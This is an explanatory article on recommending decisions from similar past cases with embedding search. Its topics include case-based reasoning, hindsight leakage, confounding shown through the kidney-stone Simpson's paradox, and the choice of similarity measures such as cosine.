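# Recommending Responses from Similar Past Cases: Embedding Search for Decision Support, and When Similar Problems Do Not Have Similar Solutions

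## How past cases are used to recommend a response, and what this assumes

Case-based reasoning is an artificial intelligence method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. It grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale on how one situation reminds people of another. According to Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), the first such program was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Many decision-support systems now apply the same idea by turning each problem into a list of numbers, finding the stored problems whose numbers are closest, and showing the decision-maker what was done in those cases.

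A *case* is a record of one past problem, the response someone chose and, if known, the outcome. The chosen response is the *recorded decision*, which may have been wrong. The *case base* is the collection of cases that the system searches. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to represent a text, an image or a record. Texts with related meanings tend to have nearby embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings serves as a measure of how different two problems are. The *nearest neighbours* of a new problem are the k stored cases whose embeddings are closest to its own, where k is often a small number such as five. A *precedent* is a past case that the system has retrieved and shown for the current decision.

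Take an invented example. A web service starts rejecting requests, and the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer alerts, has to do something about it. She can undo the latest change to the software, move traffic to another site, or block a source of traffic. Her company keeps records of past outages, among them these four:

| Outage | Alert | What the engineers found | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
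| March | Requests rejected at one site | New version released ten minutes earlier | Undo the latest change | Service recovered |
| May | Requests rejected at one site | Failing network link at that site | Move traffic to another site | Service recovered |
| June | Requests rejected at one site | One client sending forty times its usual load | Block the traffic source | Service recovered |
| August | Requests rejected at one site | New version released an hour earlier; one client sending a heavy load | Undo the latest change | No effect; blocking the client then worked |

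A system that searched on the alert alone would find four equally close neighbours and three different first responses. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an incident-diagnosis system at Meta, describes a class of real outages like this, in which a service suddenly rejected more requests and its processes kept terminating. The cause could be a failing service upstream, test or other traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible form. Each cause needed different evidence and a different remedy, and nobody could identify the cause from the symptom alone.

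### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps, and their division has become the standard one.

The system first retrieves the most similar past case or cases. In the programs of the 1980s and 1990s, developers usually decided by hand which features to compare and how much weight to give each. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes two common rules for what to return: the k most similar cases, or every case whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. Systems that search embeddings use the same two rules, but the features come from a trained model.

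The next step is *reuse*, in which the system carries the old response over to the new problem. If the answer is one of a few fixed classes, the system can copy it. Otherwise it has to adapt the old response to the differences between the two situations. Suppose the engineer's nearest neighbour is the March outage, where the response was to withdraw a new version, but tonight's latest change is an edited configuration file. "Undo the latest change" then involves different commands and risks. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish adapting the old solution from replaying the method that produced it, and this distinction matters for outages.

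To *revise* is to test the proposed response and repair it if it fails. This step usually takes place outside the system, because somebody has to apply the response to the real problem and check the result. An engineer may know within minutes whether the service has recovered. In medicine, Aamodt and Plaza point out, the result of a treatment may take from a few hours to several months to appear. The new case can enter the case base in the meantime, but it needs to be marked as unevaluated.

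The last step is to *retain* the experience by storing the new problem, the response and whatever people learned about how well it worked, so that later searches can find them. Failures should be stored too. The August outage in the table is useful because it records that undoing the change did not help.

Many systems perform only the first step and part of the second. They retrieve cases, propose the old responses, and leave a person to judge and adapt them. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, attributes this "retrieve and propose" design to the difficulty of automatic adaptation. Developers normally wrote adaptation as a set of rules, and good rules require a theory of the field that explains why a remedy works and what has to change when the circumstances do. Developers had often turned to cases because they had no such theory, so at the adaptation step they faced the rule-writing they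 had hoped to avoid.

Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, had already argued for the same division of labour. Computers are good at remembering, so the system should supply the analogous cases and the person should make the decision. By 1994 help desks had become a fast-growing application of this kind, in which the system retrieved cases for the operator to read.

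The technical obstacle is weaker now. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) reviews work in which language models assess the similarity of cases and adapt old solutions without hand-written rules. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) finds, however, that most such systems still mainly give the model past cases as examples. Even when a model adapts a response fluently, the revise step is still needed, because someone has to find out whether the response works. In Meta's system, agents built on language models investigate the incident, and people decide how to mitigate it.

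### Reasons for working from cases

The oldest argument for using past cases is that nobody has to write rules. Experts often struggle to explain how they decide, and the rules they write may not capture what they do. Leake adds that experts who resist turning their knowledge into rules are often eager to tell stories about cases they have handled. In some jobs, people already write these records as part of their work, as on-call teams do when they document an outage. Maintenance can also be easier, because users can add missing cases without a specialist and the case base has to cover only the problems that actually occur.

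The savings are smaller than this suggests, at least in the one early project for which Aamodt and Plaza give detailed figures. Engineers at Electric Boat, the shipbuilding division of General Dynamics, first wrote a rule-based system for selecting and adjusting valves in on-board pipelines. It did well in early tests but proved brittle and hard to maintain, and a case-based system replaced it in 1990. Each system took about five person-years to develop, and the developers used the old rules to structure the cases and fill the first case base. The savings came from using the case-based system. Over roughly ten months, the company handled 20,000 problems at about 10% below the cost of its manual procedures, saving an estimated $240,000 against total development costs of $750,000.

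Another reason is that users can inspect the result. A rule-based system can only justify its advice by pointing to its rules, which the user may not understand or accept, whereas a case-based system can show the past case itself. Leake thought this would give users compelling support for the system's conclusions. With embeddings, the advantage is only partial. The engineer can read the whole record of the March outage, but she cannot tell from several hundred numbers why the model placed that outage close to hers, so she has to judge for herself whether the two are similar in ways that matter.

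Cases also record what went wrong. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs, sees a similar combination of measurements, and remembers a mistake from one of them in time to avoid repeating it. *STAIR* (2026), a planning framework for incident response, stores each past action with the state of the system beforehand and the effect that followed. It then retrieves both effective and high-risk actions, using the high-risk ones as warnings. A system can give such warnings only if the organisation records its failures as well as its successes.

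### The two assumptions

Leake bases the method on two assumptions, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the types of problem a reasoner meets tend to recur. Leake and Wilson (1999), in *When Experience Is Wrong*, called the first *problem-solution regularity* and the second *problem-distribution regularity*, and warned that neither is guaranteed. Each can hold without the other. The engineer's company may see the same alert every month but need a different response each time. Or similar outages may reliably need similar responses, but tonight's outage may resemble none of the stored cases.

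The assumption of problem-distribution regularity suits cloud operations. *TSG Suggester* (2026), a system that recommends troubleshooting guides, is based on the observation that many incidents repeat earlier ones, so the right procedure is already written down and the engineer has to find it.

Problem-solution regularity is harder to pin down, and an inequality helps. Let x and y be two problems, and let s(x) and s(y) be the right responses to them. The assumption is that for some constant L, the same for every pair of problems,

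distance between s(x) and s(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y.

Mathematicians call a function with this property Lipschitz continuous. *k∗-Nearest Neighbors* (2017), a paper on predicting a number from a weighted average of neighbours, uses the same condition and describes it as rather standard for this family of methods.

The constant L limits how fast the right response can change as the problem changes. If L is small, a neighbour at a moderate distance is still a good guide, but if L is large, a slight difference between two problems can go with a completely different response, and only near-duplicates can be trusted. For the engineer's three options, count the distance between two responses as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Two outages that need different responses must then satisfy 1 ≤ L × distance, so any two outages closer than 1/L must share a response. That covers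 every neighbour closer than 0.5 when L = 2, but only those closer than 0.02 when L = 50, and the company would then need a vastly larger case base to have one that close for most new outages. Two outages with identical descriptions but different right responses, like March and June as the alert describes them, break the inequality for every L.

When the response is not a choice among a few fixed options, someone has to define the distance between solutions. Leake and Wilson suggest basing it on the purpose of the retrieval, for instance by measuring the time needed to adapt the old solution to the new problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Case-Base Maintenance* (2001), Wilson stresses the gap between this real distance and the one the system uses to search. The search distance reflects the similarity measure that the developers built in, and the case it ranks closest is not guaranteed to be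 useful.

Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a proof by Boi Faltings that, in simple scenarios, similar problems have similar solutions in expectation. They also cite empirical support from many real domains, but note that several researchers doubt whether the most similar case is generally the most useful one. These points are compatible, because an assumption that holds on average can fail badly in one region of the case base. The engineer needs it to hold for the outage in front of her. The constant L describes real records poorly because a single unusual pair of cases sets it for the entire collection. Counting how often neighbours share the same correct response gives a better picture.

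### The choice of description

The distance in the inequality is between descriptions of problems, and people choose those descriptions. Leake's claim that similar problems will have similar solutions is conditional on describing the problems in the right way. Wilson's example is a route planner that reuses old routes without recording the direction of travel. It may do well for years, then fail in a district full of one-way streets, where the same two endpoints need different routes there and back.

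The same is true of the outages in the table. If they are described only by the alert, they are identical and the assumption fails. If the description also includes the time since the last release and the largest client's share of traffic, the March, May and June outages are far enough apart to satisfy the inequality with the same responses and a modest L.

*ARGUS* (2026) reports this problem in a system that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across clusters of machines. Kubernetes alerts for unrelated incidents share so much vocabulary that their embeddings are similar. The system therefore uses a conservative threshold for showing a past incident, especially since it had only ten to search. It also computes each stored embedding from the root cause as well as the description, so the embeddings of incidents with the same alert name but different faults are further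 apart. But the root cause of a new alert is not yet known, so the search has to start without the detail that best separates the stored cases.

Adding detail to the case descriptions does not always help, because each added particular, such as the exact version number or the hour of the day, pushes all the cases further apart. If the descriptions are detailed enough to make each outage unique, a new outage has no close neighbours. More detail tends to improve problem-solution regularity but worsens problem-distribution regularity, so a designer has to compromise between them.

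Designers face a similar choice about what to store as the solution. Ghosh and colleagues studied what stayed the same when Meta's rejected-request incidents recurred. The affected service, the recent changes and the source of traffic differed each time, but requests took the same paths through the system, and the same comparisons and checks told one cause from another. They conclude that a similar incident can suggest hypotheses but is not evidence about the current system. On that view, the engineer should reuse the step of checking for a recent release from the March outage, which is sound advice even if the cause this time turns out to be a single client.

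## Recording cases, and what a recorded outcome shows

The company's table of four outages has a column for what the engineers found, which someone filled in after each outage ended. When the June alert arrived, nobody yet knew that one client was sending forty times its usual load. The person on call had to choose a response from a symptom and some graphs. To help with the next choice, a record has to show what was known at the time and keep it separate from what people learned later.

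### What a usable record holds

The August outage takes up one row of the table, but the engineers took two actions, on different information and with different effects. A fuller record might look like this:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the time | Requests rejected at one site; new version released an hour earlier | The same, plus: undoing the release changed nothing; one client is sending a heavy load |
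| Response | Undo the latest change | Block the client |
| Reason | The release was the only recent change, and undoing it takes two minutes | The client's load rose just before the alert |
| Effect | Rejections unchanged after ten minutes | Rejections stopped within three minutes |
| Conditions | Software version, spare capacity at other sites | The same |
| Learned later | The release was harmless | The client had a faulty retry loop |

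The record also needs the date of the decision and the date the outcome became known, which in a lawsuit can be years later.

People recording a case most often leave out the reason for the decision, though it is much easier to write down on the day than to reconstruct later. According to the review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after an incident, documents the rationale for decisions as well as the cause, the affected components and the type of fix. Actual reports are less consistent, and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose cloud outages, uses public reports that differ in detail, terminology and technical depth. Its researchers had to label the causes and remedies themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have misread some incidents because they did not own them.

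### Hindsight leakage

Suppose the March report begins, "A faulty release caused one site to reject requests." To test the search, the developers remove that report from the case base and use its text as the query. The search finds other reports about faulty releases, nearly all of which ended with someone undoing the release, so the test looks like a success. Once the system is in service, the query is "Requests rejected at one site." It doesn't mention the faulty release, which produced the matches in the test, because the user doesn't yet know the cause.

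This is *hindsight leakage*, where the description of a past problem contains information that became available only after the decision. Storing the root cause is harmless in itself, and *ARGUS* stores it to keep unrelated faults apart. The problem arises when test queries contain it. Ghosh and colleagues found the same mixture of earlier and later information in Meta's postmortems, so their system rewrites each one into separate descriptions of symptoms, cause and remedy.

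Court decisions make it possible to measure the effect, because judges write the facts of a case after deciding it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Their models saw a short label for each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost or received some other ruling. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but legal annotators still found wording that gave it away in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

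The best model scored 62.27 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally, against about 51 for legal experts who read the same text. The researchers listed 200 three-word phrases that hinted at the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only those phrases, 4% of the vocabulary, scored 56.07. Nearly all the trained classifiers, including one that used sentence embeddings, did better on the claims with giveaway language than on the others.

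When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it scored 61.62, hardly worse than before. They conclude that judgments contain useful information once cleaned. That is probably right, but the cleaning was rough. A language model chose the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with it only 53% of the time, so other hints may have remained. Judges also select which facts to mention, and removing phrases can't undo that selection. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which accuracy fell when researchers replaced summaries of judgments with documents from before the judgment. They add that those documents may also have lacked relevant facts, so leakage alone may not explain the drop.

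It is safer to record each case as it stood when the decision was made. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in heavy-vehicle software, gives the diagnosing system a copy of the code from just before the fix, with a limited stretch of earlier history and nothing later. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 102,721 American lawsuits, making a new forecast at every filing from the documents on the record by then. It uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier cases, and counts only those that courts or parties had resolved before the new case began, which requires the second date, the date of resolution.

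Under these restrictions, 61% of their forecasts were correct, against 45% for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome. The five most informative inputs were all measures of how often plaintiffs had won in similar earlier cases. These measures added little accuracy, since a model with only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties, reached 58%.

Where nobody saved the earlier state, a reviewer can check the description one statement at a time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) sets out the test for language models that forecast past events. Let τ(c) be the earliest time at which people knew claim c or could have worked it out, and let t be the time of the decision. The claim leaks if

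τ(c) > t.

A test query based on the March report should keep "one site is rejecting requests", which was in the alert, and "a new version went out ten minutes earlier". It should leave out "a faulty release", because the engineers established that only half an hour later. A language model's training data may also include the published report or judgment, and cleaning the query won't fix that.

### Recording states, actions and effects

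*STAIR*, the planning framework for responding to cyberattacks, avoids most of this by building its case base from individual actions instead of finished reports. Each record holds the earlier state, the action, its effect, the stage of the response and a summary of what the tools returned. The state is a graph of the machines, files and attack steps discovered so far. The system updates the graph after every action, so the stored graph holds only what responders had found by then.

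The framework also distinguishes between whether a command ran and whether it achieved anything. Before and after each action, it checks, for example, whether a malicious process is running and whether customers can reach the service. It then compares the two results and labels the action effective, high-risk or ineffective. The model that plans the actions has no access to these checks, so it cannot tailor its actions to pass them.

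In one test incident, an attacker was sending database commands through a website's search page. The case base supplied a rule blocking such queries, which had worked before, and an action that had stopped an attack but caused too much disruption by shutting down the web service. The planner adapted the blocking rule, and the checks confirmed that the attack now failed and the site was still up.

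One success may be luck, so STAIR groups records in which responders took the same kind of action in similar circumstances and counts how often each effect followed. The planner receives up to three effective and three high-risk examples. It does not receive the ineffective ones directly, and this omission would hide the lesson of the August outage.

The researchers measured the value of these records by comparing results on 14 simulated incidents with and without the case base. Without it, the recovery score fell from 0.91 to 0.79, the score for keeping services running fell from 1.00 to 0.70, and the rate of damage to legitimate services rose from zero to 0.30. Much of the benefit therefore lay in avoiding harm. However, 12 of the 14 incidents belonged to families of attack that the case base already covered, and the researchers had written the checks for each incident in advance. A company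 facing a new kind of outage has no similar cases to draw on and no checks written in advance.

A record needs to include the incident's final outcome as well as each action's immediate effect, because even a carefully checked effect covers only one step. When the researchers also removed the graph and the planning stages, the share of actions that made verified progress rose from 0.34 to 0.42, while the overall score fell from 0.95 to 0.60. In another run, a competing agent deleted a file that the attacker had planted but left the upload route open, and the file came back when the attack was repeated.

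### Why "it worked last time" is weak evidence

Even clean records can leave out the conditions a response depended on. Suppose they show that moving traffic to another site restored service in 19 of 20 outages. The engineers moved traffic only when the other site had room for it, but nobody wrote that down because everyone on the team knew it. A system that ranks responses by past success will put this one first even when the other site is full.

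Epidemiologists call this problem *confounding by indication*. The circumstances that lead someone to choose a response (the indication) also affect the outcome, so the success rate reflects both how good the response is and how favorable the situations were in which people chose it. This can make a response look better than it is, as it does here, or make a good response look bad if people use it only when everything else has failed.

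Missing failures also distort the success rate. Suppose engineers try a remedy 20 times and it works 12 times, or 60%. They record every success but only two of the eight failures, because after a failure they were busy trying something else. The case base now shows 12 successes in 14 attempts, or 86%. Cases can also be missing because they have not ended yet. Lera and colleagues found that lawsuits that are hard to predict last longer, so the recent cases that have finished will tend to be the easier ones to predict.

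The record also cannot show what would have happened if the engineer had acted differently. Y(A) is the outcome of a case if she undoes the release, and Y(B) is its outcome if she blocks the client. Each case has both, but the record holds only the result of the course she takes first. In March the service recovered after somebody undid the release, but it might have recovered anyway, since people act when a problem is at its worst and some problems then pass. The success rate of A in the records is the average of Y(A) over the cases where people chose A. The engineer wants the average of Y(A) over all cases like hers, including those where people chose B. The two averages are equal if, among cases like hers, the choice was unrelated to the prospects of success, but skilled people choose the action they think is more likely to work.

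### The kidney-stone data

The standard example is a study of kidney stones. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for 1,052 patients, of whom 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small puncture in the skin. A treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm.

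The table gives the results by stone size, as reproduced in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012). *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) takes its failure counts from the original tables, and they match the counts here exactly.

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
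| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The keyhole operation does better overall, but open surgery does better for both small and large stones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors knew the size of each stone and gave the less invasive keyhole operation to most patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. Among keyhole patients, 77% had small stones, compared with 25% of those who had open surgery.

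Suppose a hospital puts these 700 patients into a case base that records age, symptoms and medical history but not stone size. A new patient arrives with a small stone, and the system retrieves 100 neighbours. If nothing recorded is related to stone size, those neighbours will include about 50 who had open surgery, with 39 successes, and about 50 who had the keyhole operation, with 41. The system therefore recommends the keyhole operation, although among patients with small stones open surgery succeeded more often, by 93% to 87%.

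Adding stone size to the description is necessary, but it does not help a system that only counts successes. Among 100 neighbours who all have small stones, about 24 had open surgery, with 23 successes, and 76 had the keyhole operation, with 66, so the keyhole operation has far more successes. For a patient with a large stone, the count favours open surgery by about 56 successes to 16. These counts reflect which operation doctors usually chose, which may be worth knowing but is no evidence about which operation works better.

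A fairer comparison asks what would have happened if all 700 patients had received the same operation. They included 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones. Applying each operation's success rates to those numbers gives

open surgery: (357 × 81/87 + 343 × 192/263) / 700 = 83%

keyhole operation: (357 × 234/270 + 343 × 55/80) / 700 = 78%.

The original figures are reversed. A hospital that switched everyone to the keyhole operation, expecting 83% success, would get 78%. Bottou and colleagues predict this disappointment for anyone who acts on the overall rates.

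These results are not enough to decide how to treat a kidney stone. The gap for large stones is four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, as one of the two groups had 80 patients. Charig and colleagues also estimated that open surgery cost the National Health Service £3,500, nearly twice as much as the keyhole operation at £1,861. A third treatment, which breaks up the stones with shock waves, succeeded in 92% of patients and was the cheapest, although its success rate may also depend on which patients doctors chose for it.

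Splitting the records by size works here because doctors knew the size before they chose. Splitting by something that happens later can create a false pattern. Nickerson and Brown discuss a dispute of this kind over whether low birth weight leads to high blood pressure in adults. The link can appear or reverse when researchers adjust for adult weight, and some epidemiologists reject the adjustment because birth weight influences adult weight. They conclude that statistics alone cannot decide which adjustment is right, and that one needs to know what causes what. An engineer can sensibly compare outages by spare capacity at the time of the alert, but not by how many customers complained, because the response itself affects the complaints. Avoiding leakage depends on the same distinction between what people knew at the time and what they learned later.

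It is also hard to know when to stop splitting cases into groups. Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in ads on the search engine Bing. Users clicked the second ad on a page 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when it had a low one. When they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the difference reversed in both groups. They suspect that people making commercial searches click more on everything, but they warn that another unknown factor could reverse the result again. Choosing the treatment at random removes the problem, because the choice then doesn't depend on the patient's condition, recorded or not.

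### The "green button"

Doctors have faced this question for some time, because electronic records hold the histories of many patients like the one in front of them. In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014) proposed a record-system function that would let clinicians consult those histories during a visit. In *Real-time big data analytics for clinical care*, John Halamka described it as instant access to outcomes, costs and risks for patients who match a given profile.

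The argument for the button is that many decisions have no better evidence to draw on. Randomised trials are expensive and often admit only a narrow range of patients. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside*, a later framework for the same idea, notes that trials typically exclude people with several illnesses, so guidelines based on trials may not apply to them. Guidelines also tend to include little about side effects and long-term results.

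The kidney-stone table illustrates the obvious objection to the proposal. A doctor who pressed the button in a hospital that did not record stone size would see success rates of 83% and 78% and choose the first operation, which is less likely to succeed for her patient. Matching patients on many characteristics reduces this risk, but it leaves fewer patients to compare and cannot account for unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. According to the proposal, the American health privacy rule might also need revision.

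Longhurst and his colleagues anticipated part of this. They intended the button for decisions where no trial evidence exists, and they wanted to use doctors' queries to identify which questions most needed a randomised trial. A close result in the records would lead to a trial, which hospitals could run through the same record system. Shah later argued for an "informatics consult", a service that would use aggregate patient records to help with bedside care. In *Can such a service be supported by the OHDSI community and tools?*, he put the idea to a research network that studies health records. Patrick Ryan replied that it was among the most exciting opportunities in the field. Unlike the button, such a service can at least put someone who understands confounding between the database and the doctor.

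*Percutaneous Nephrolithotomy vs Ureteroscopy for Kidney Stones in Children* (2025) compared the keyhole operation with ureteroscopy, in which the surgeon passes a thin instrument up the urinary tract. To make the comparison fairer, it weighted the patients so that the two groups had similar recorded characteristics. The keyhole operation cleared the stones in 67.2% of children and ureteroscopy in 73.4%, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 28 percentage points in favour of ureteroscopy to 15 in favour of the keyhole operation. For stones larger than 15 mm, the keyhole operation's clearance rate was 94.0%, so a button that returned one overall rate would have misled the parents of a child with a large stone.

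In the lawsuit forecasts of 2026, the outcomes of similar cases were the strongest signal that Lera and colleagues had. Their model estimates how a case will end if the parties and the judge behave as such people usually do. But a plaintiff deciding whether to accept a settlement needs to know how the case would end under each choice, and records of similar cases can be useful for forecasting the ending while being a poor guide to that comparison. For example, a system could use the choice of operation to guess the size of a patient's stone, and so predict recovery more accurately, without learning anything about which operation is better.

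### What the organisation can do

Recording the reason for each choice is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. The one-line note "other site had spare capacity" would have stopped the system from recommending a move to a full site. Reasons also show which conditions the description should include. If engineers keep mentioning spare capacity, the developers should add a field for it and fill it in automatically for every new outage.

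The system can then compare the success rates of different responses using only cases that match on the conditions people knew about when they chose. This often leaves very few cases, and the display should give the number. Four successes out of five is an 80% success rate, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. In the kidney-stone data, about one in four searches for the five nearest patients with small stones would find no one who had open surgery. Distinguishing a 93% success rate from one of 87% with reasonable confidence takes about 340 patients on each treatment, but only 87 patients with small stones had open surgery.

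Recording failed responses takes deliberate effort, because people rarely enjoy writing them up. A system that logs each action as the engineer takes it, as STAIR does, will catch failures that a report written the next morning leaves out. The display should show these failures beside the successes, along with the responses that nobody has tried. "Undone in seven similar outages, recovered in five, never compared with waiting" gives the engineer a much better idea of the evidence than "71% success".

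When the records don't show which of two responses works better, and the people responsible see no reason to prefer either, they can choose at random and record that they did. Ten outages handled this way may still be too few to show which response is better, but engineers won't have skewed the comparison by choosing one response for the easier outages.

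## Turning cases into embeddings and searching them

The company in the running example now has several thousand outage records that separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later. Before any alerts arrive, developers choose which fields to embed, encode them with a model, normalise the vectors (scale them all to length 1) and build an index, a data structure for finding close vectors quickly. When an alert arrives, the system encodes it the same way and searches the index. It then filters out cases that cannot apply, re-ranks the rest with a slower model, and uses the results to recommend a response.

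Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, built most of this pipeline from 101,308 incidents that a large cloud provider recorded over 21 months. On-call engineers write in a hurry and without a template, so the researchers first removed images and stack traces, the lists of function calls that a failing program prints. Some traces were longer than 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A language model then summarized the remaining text. The researchers embedded only these summaries and searched them using the description of a new incident. Each retrieved incident came with its root cause, which was not used in the search.

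This keeps the query and the stored text alike, whereas *ARGUS* also embeds the root cause. Some facts, such as the time since a release, are safer in a separate field than in the embedded text. A text model may place "released ten minutes earlier" very close to "released ten hours earlier", and small differences in wording like this can change the right response.

### How training decides what counts as near

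Whether two outages end up close together depends on the examples that developers used to train the model. In *contrastive* training, they give it texts that belong together and texts that do not, and adjust it to pull the matching texts together and push the others apart. The simplest version uses triplets: an anchor a, a positive example p that should lie near it, and a negative example n that should lie further away. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

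loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is distance and m is a margin that the developers set. Suppose m = 0.2, the positive lies 0.5 from the anchor and the negative 0.6. The loss is 0.1, so training changes the model. Once the negative is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

Many current text models use a loss called InfoNCE, which compares the right partner with many wrong ones at once:

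loss = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, x)/τ) ].

Here s is similarity, the sum runs over the right partner and all the wrong candidates x, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the right partner scores well above every other candidate. A lower temperature puts more weight on the wrong candidates with the highest similarity scores.

Developers of general models train them largely on pairs that are easy to collect in bulk, such as questions with the passages that answer them. The two texts in a pair almost always share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the training rewards similar topics and wording. *Vector representations of text data in deep learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in methods older than contrastive training, which learned from the words that occur near each other. They could give "good" and "bad" similar vectors because people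 use the two words in similar sentences.

S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, measured the angles between embeddings from a small general model. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33 degrees apart, and "feta cheese" and "wrestling" were 62 degrees apart. Placing related terms closer together suits most searches, but if the question is who likes iced tea, someone who likes only black tea is as wrong an answer as someone who likes only wrestling.

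The company could train the model on the company's own idea of similarity. The March outage could be the anchor, and another outage fixed by undoing a release could be the positive example. The June outage, which had the same alert but involved an overloading client, would be a good negative because a general model places it much too close to the March outage. An outage in the payroll system would add little to the training because it is already far from the anchor. The developers should pick the positives by which response worked, not by the recorded decision alone. Other projects train on people's judgements of which cases look alike.

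Such training can fail to carry over to new cases. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, trained two models on BRIGHT, a set of search tasks where the right document often shares few words with the question. The models' recall, the share of the right documents that a search returns, was 96% and 98% on the training questions but 15% and 25% on new questions of the same kind. A company that trains on a few hundred triplets could easily get a model that handles those outages well but tonight's outage no better than before, so the company needs to test the model on outages left out of training.

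Training on a narrow task can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. S and colleagues trained a model to find people by their listed interests, and recall among the first ten results rose from 1% to 40%. On MS MARCO, a collection of ordinary web-search questions, the same model's recall among the first hundred fell from 63% to 38%. A similar loss could hurt an outage system, which relies on general language ability when an outage is unlike those it was trained on.

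### Cosine similarity and its critics

Most systems measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d) / (|x| |y|),

where |x| is the length of x. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If both have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same neighbours.

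Suppose the embeddings have only two coordinates. The query is (1, 1), case A is (2, 1) and case B is (1, 3). Then

cos(query, A) = 3 / (√2 × √5) = 0.949

cos(query, B) = 4 / (√2 × √10) = 0.894,

and A is the nearer case. Now multiply every second coordinate by 3, as if someone had changed its unit. The query becomes (1, 3), A becomes (2, 3) and B becomes (1, 9). A now scores 0.965 and B scores 0.978, so B has overtaken A although nothing about the cases has changed.

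Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that training can leave this scale undetermined. They studied recommender models that give every user and every item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Suppose case A is an item. For a user with vector (3, 6), the prediction is 3×2 + 6×1 = 12. If the item coordinates are stretched as before and every user's second coordinate is divided by 3, the user becomes (3, 2) and the prediction is 3×2 + 2×3 = 12 again. Every prediction stays the same, so the training data can't determine which version to use, even though the two versions differ in which items are similar.

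This depends on how developers keep the learned numbers small. One common method penalises only the combined matrix that produces the predictions, and stretching does not change that matrix. In an extreme case that Steck and colleagues worked out, one permitted rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero. Another common method penalises the user numbers and the item numbers separately, which fixes the scale and makes the similarities unique, although the researchers left open whether they are the best ones.

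Their proof covers only linear models, and their experiment used simulated data, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any. Others have applied the warning more widely. *GLARE* (2024), which describes a system that matches legal appeals to themes, cites it as a reason to try keyword search alongside cosine similarity. Trying both was sensible, but the system's embeddings came from a language model, which the proof does not cover.

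*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training on one measure and searching with another. Training that forces every item vector to length 1 rules out the stretched vectors, because stretching changes their lengths. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the vectors' directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks that stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can preserve the length of some vectors, but this cannot hold for every vector in a varied collection. The conclusion therefore stands for models trained on cosine similarity, including the usual sentence-embedding models. Steck and colleagues had already listed such training as one remedy.

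Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this on real text models, comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. On the ten encoders whose vectors spread out evenly, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001. On the nine whose variation was concentrated in a few coordinates, the improvement averaged 0.055. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost accuracy. An encoder's training usually predicted which group it fell into, but E5-Mistral was in the concentrated group despite being trained on cosine.

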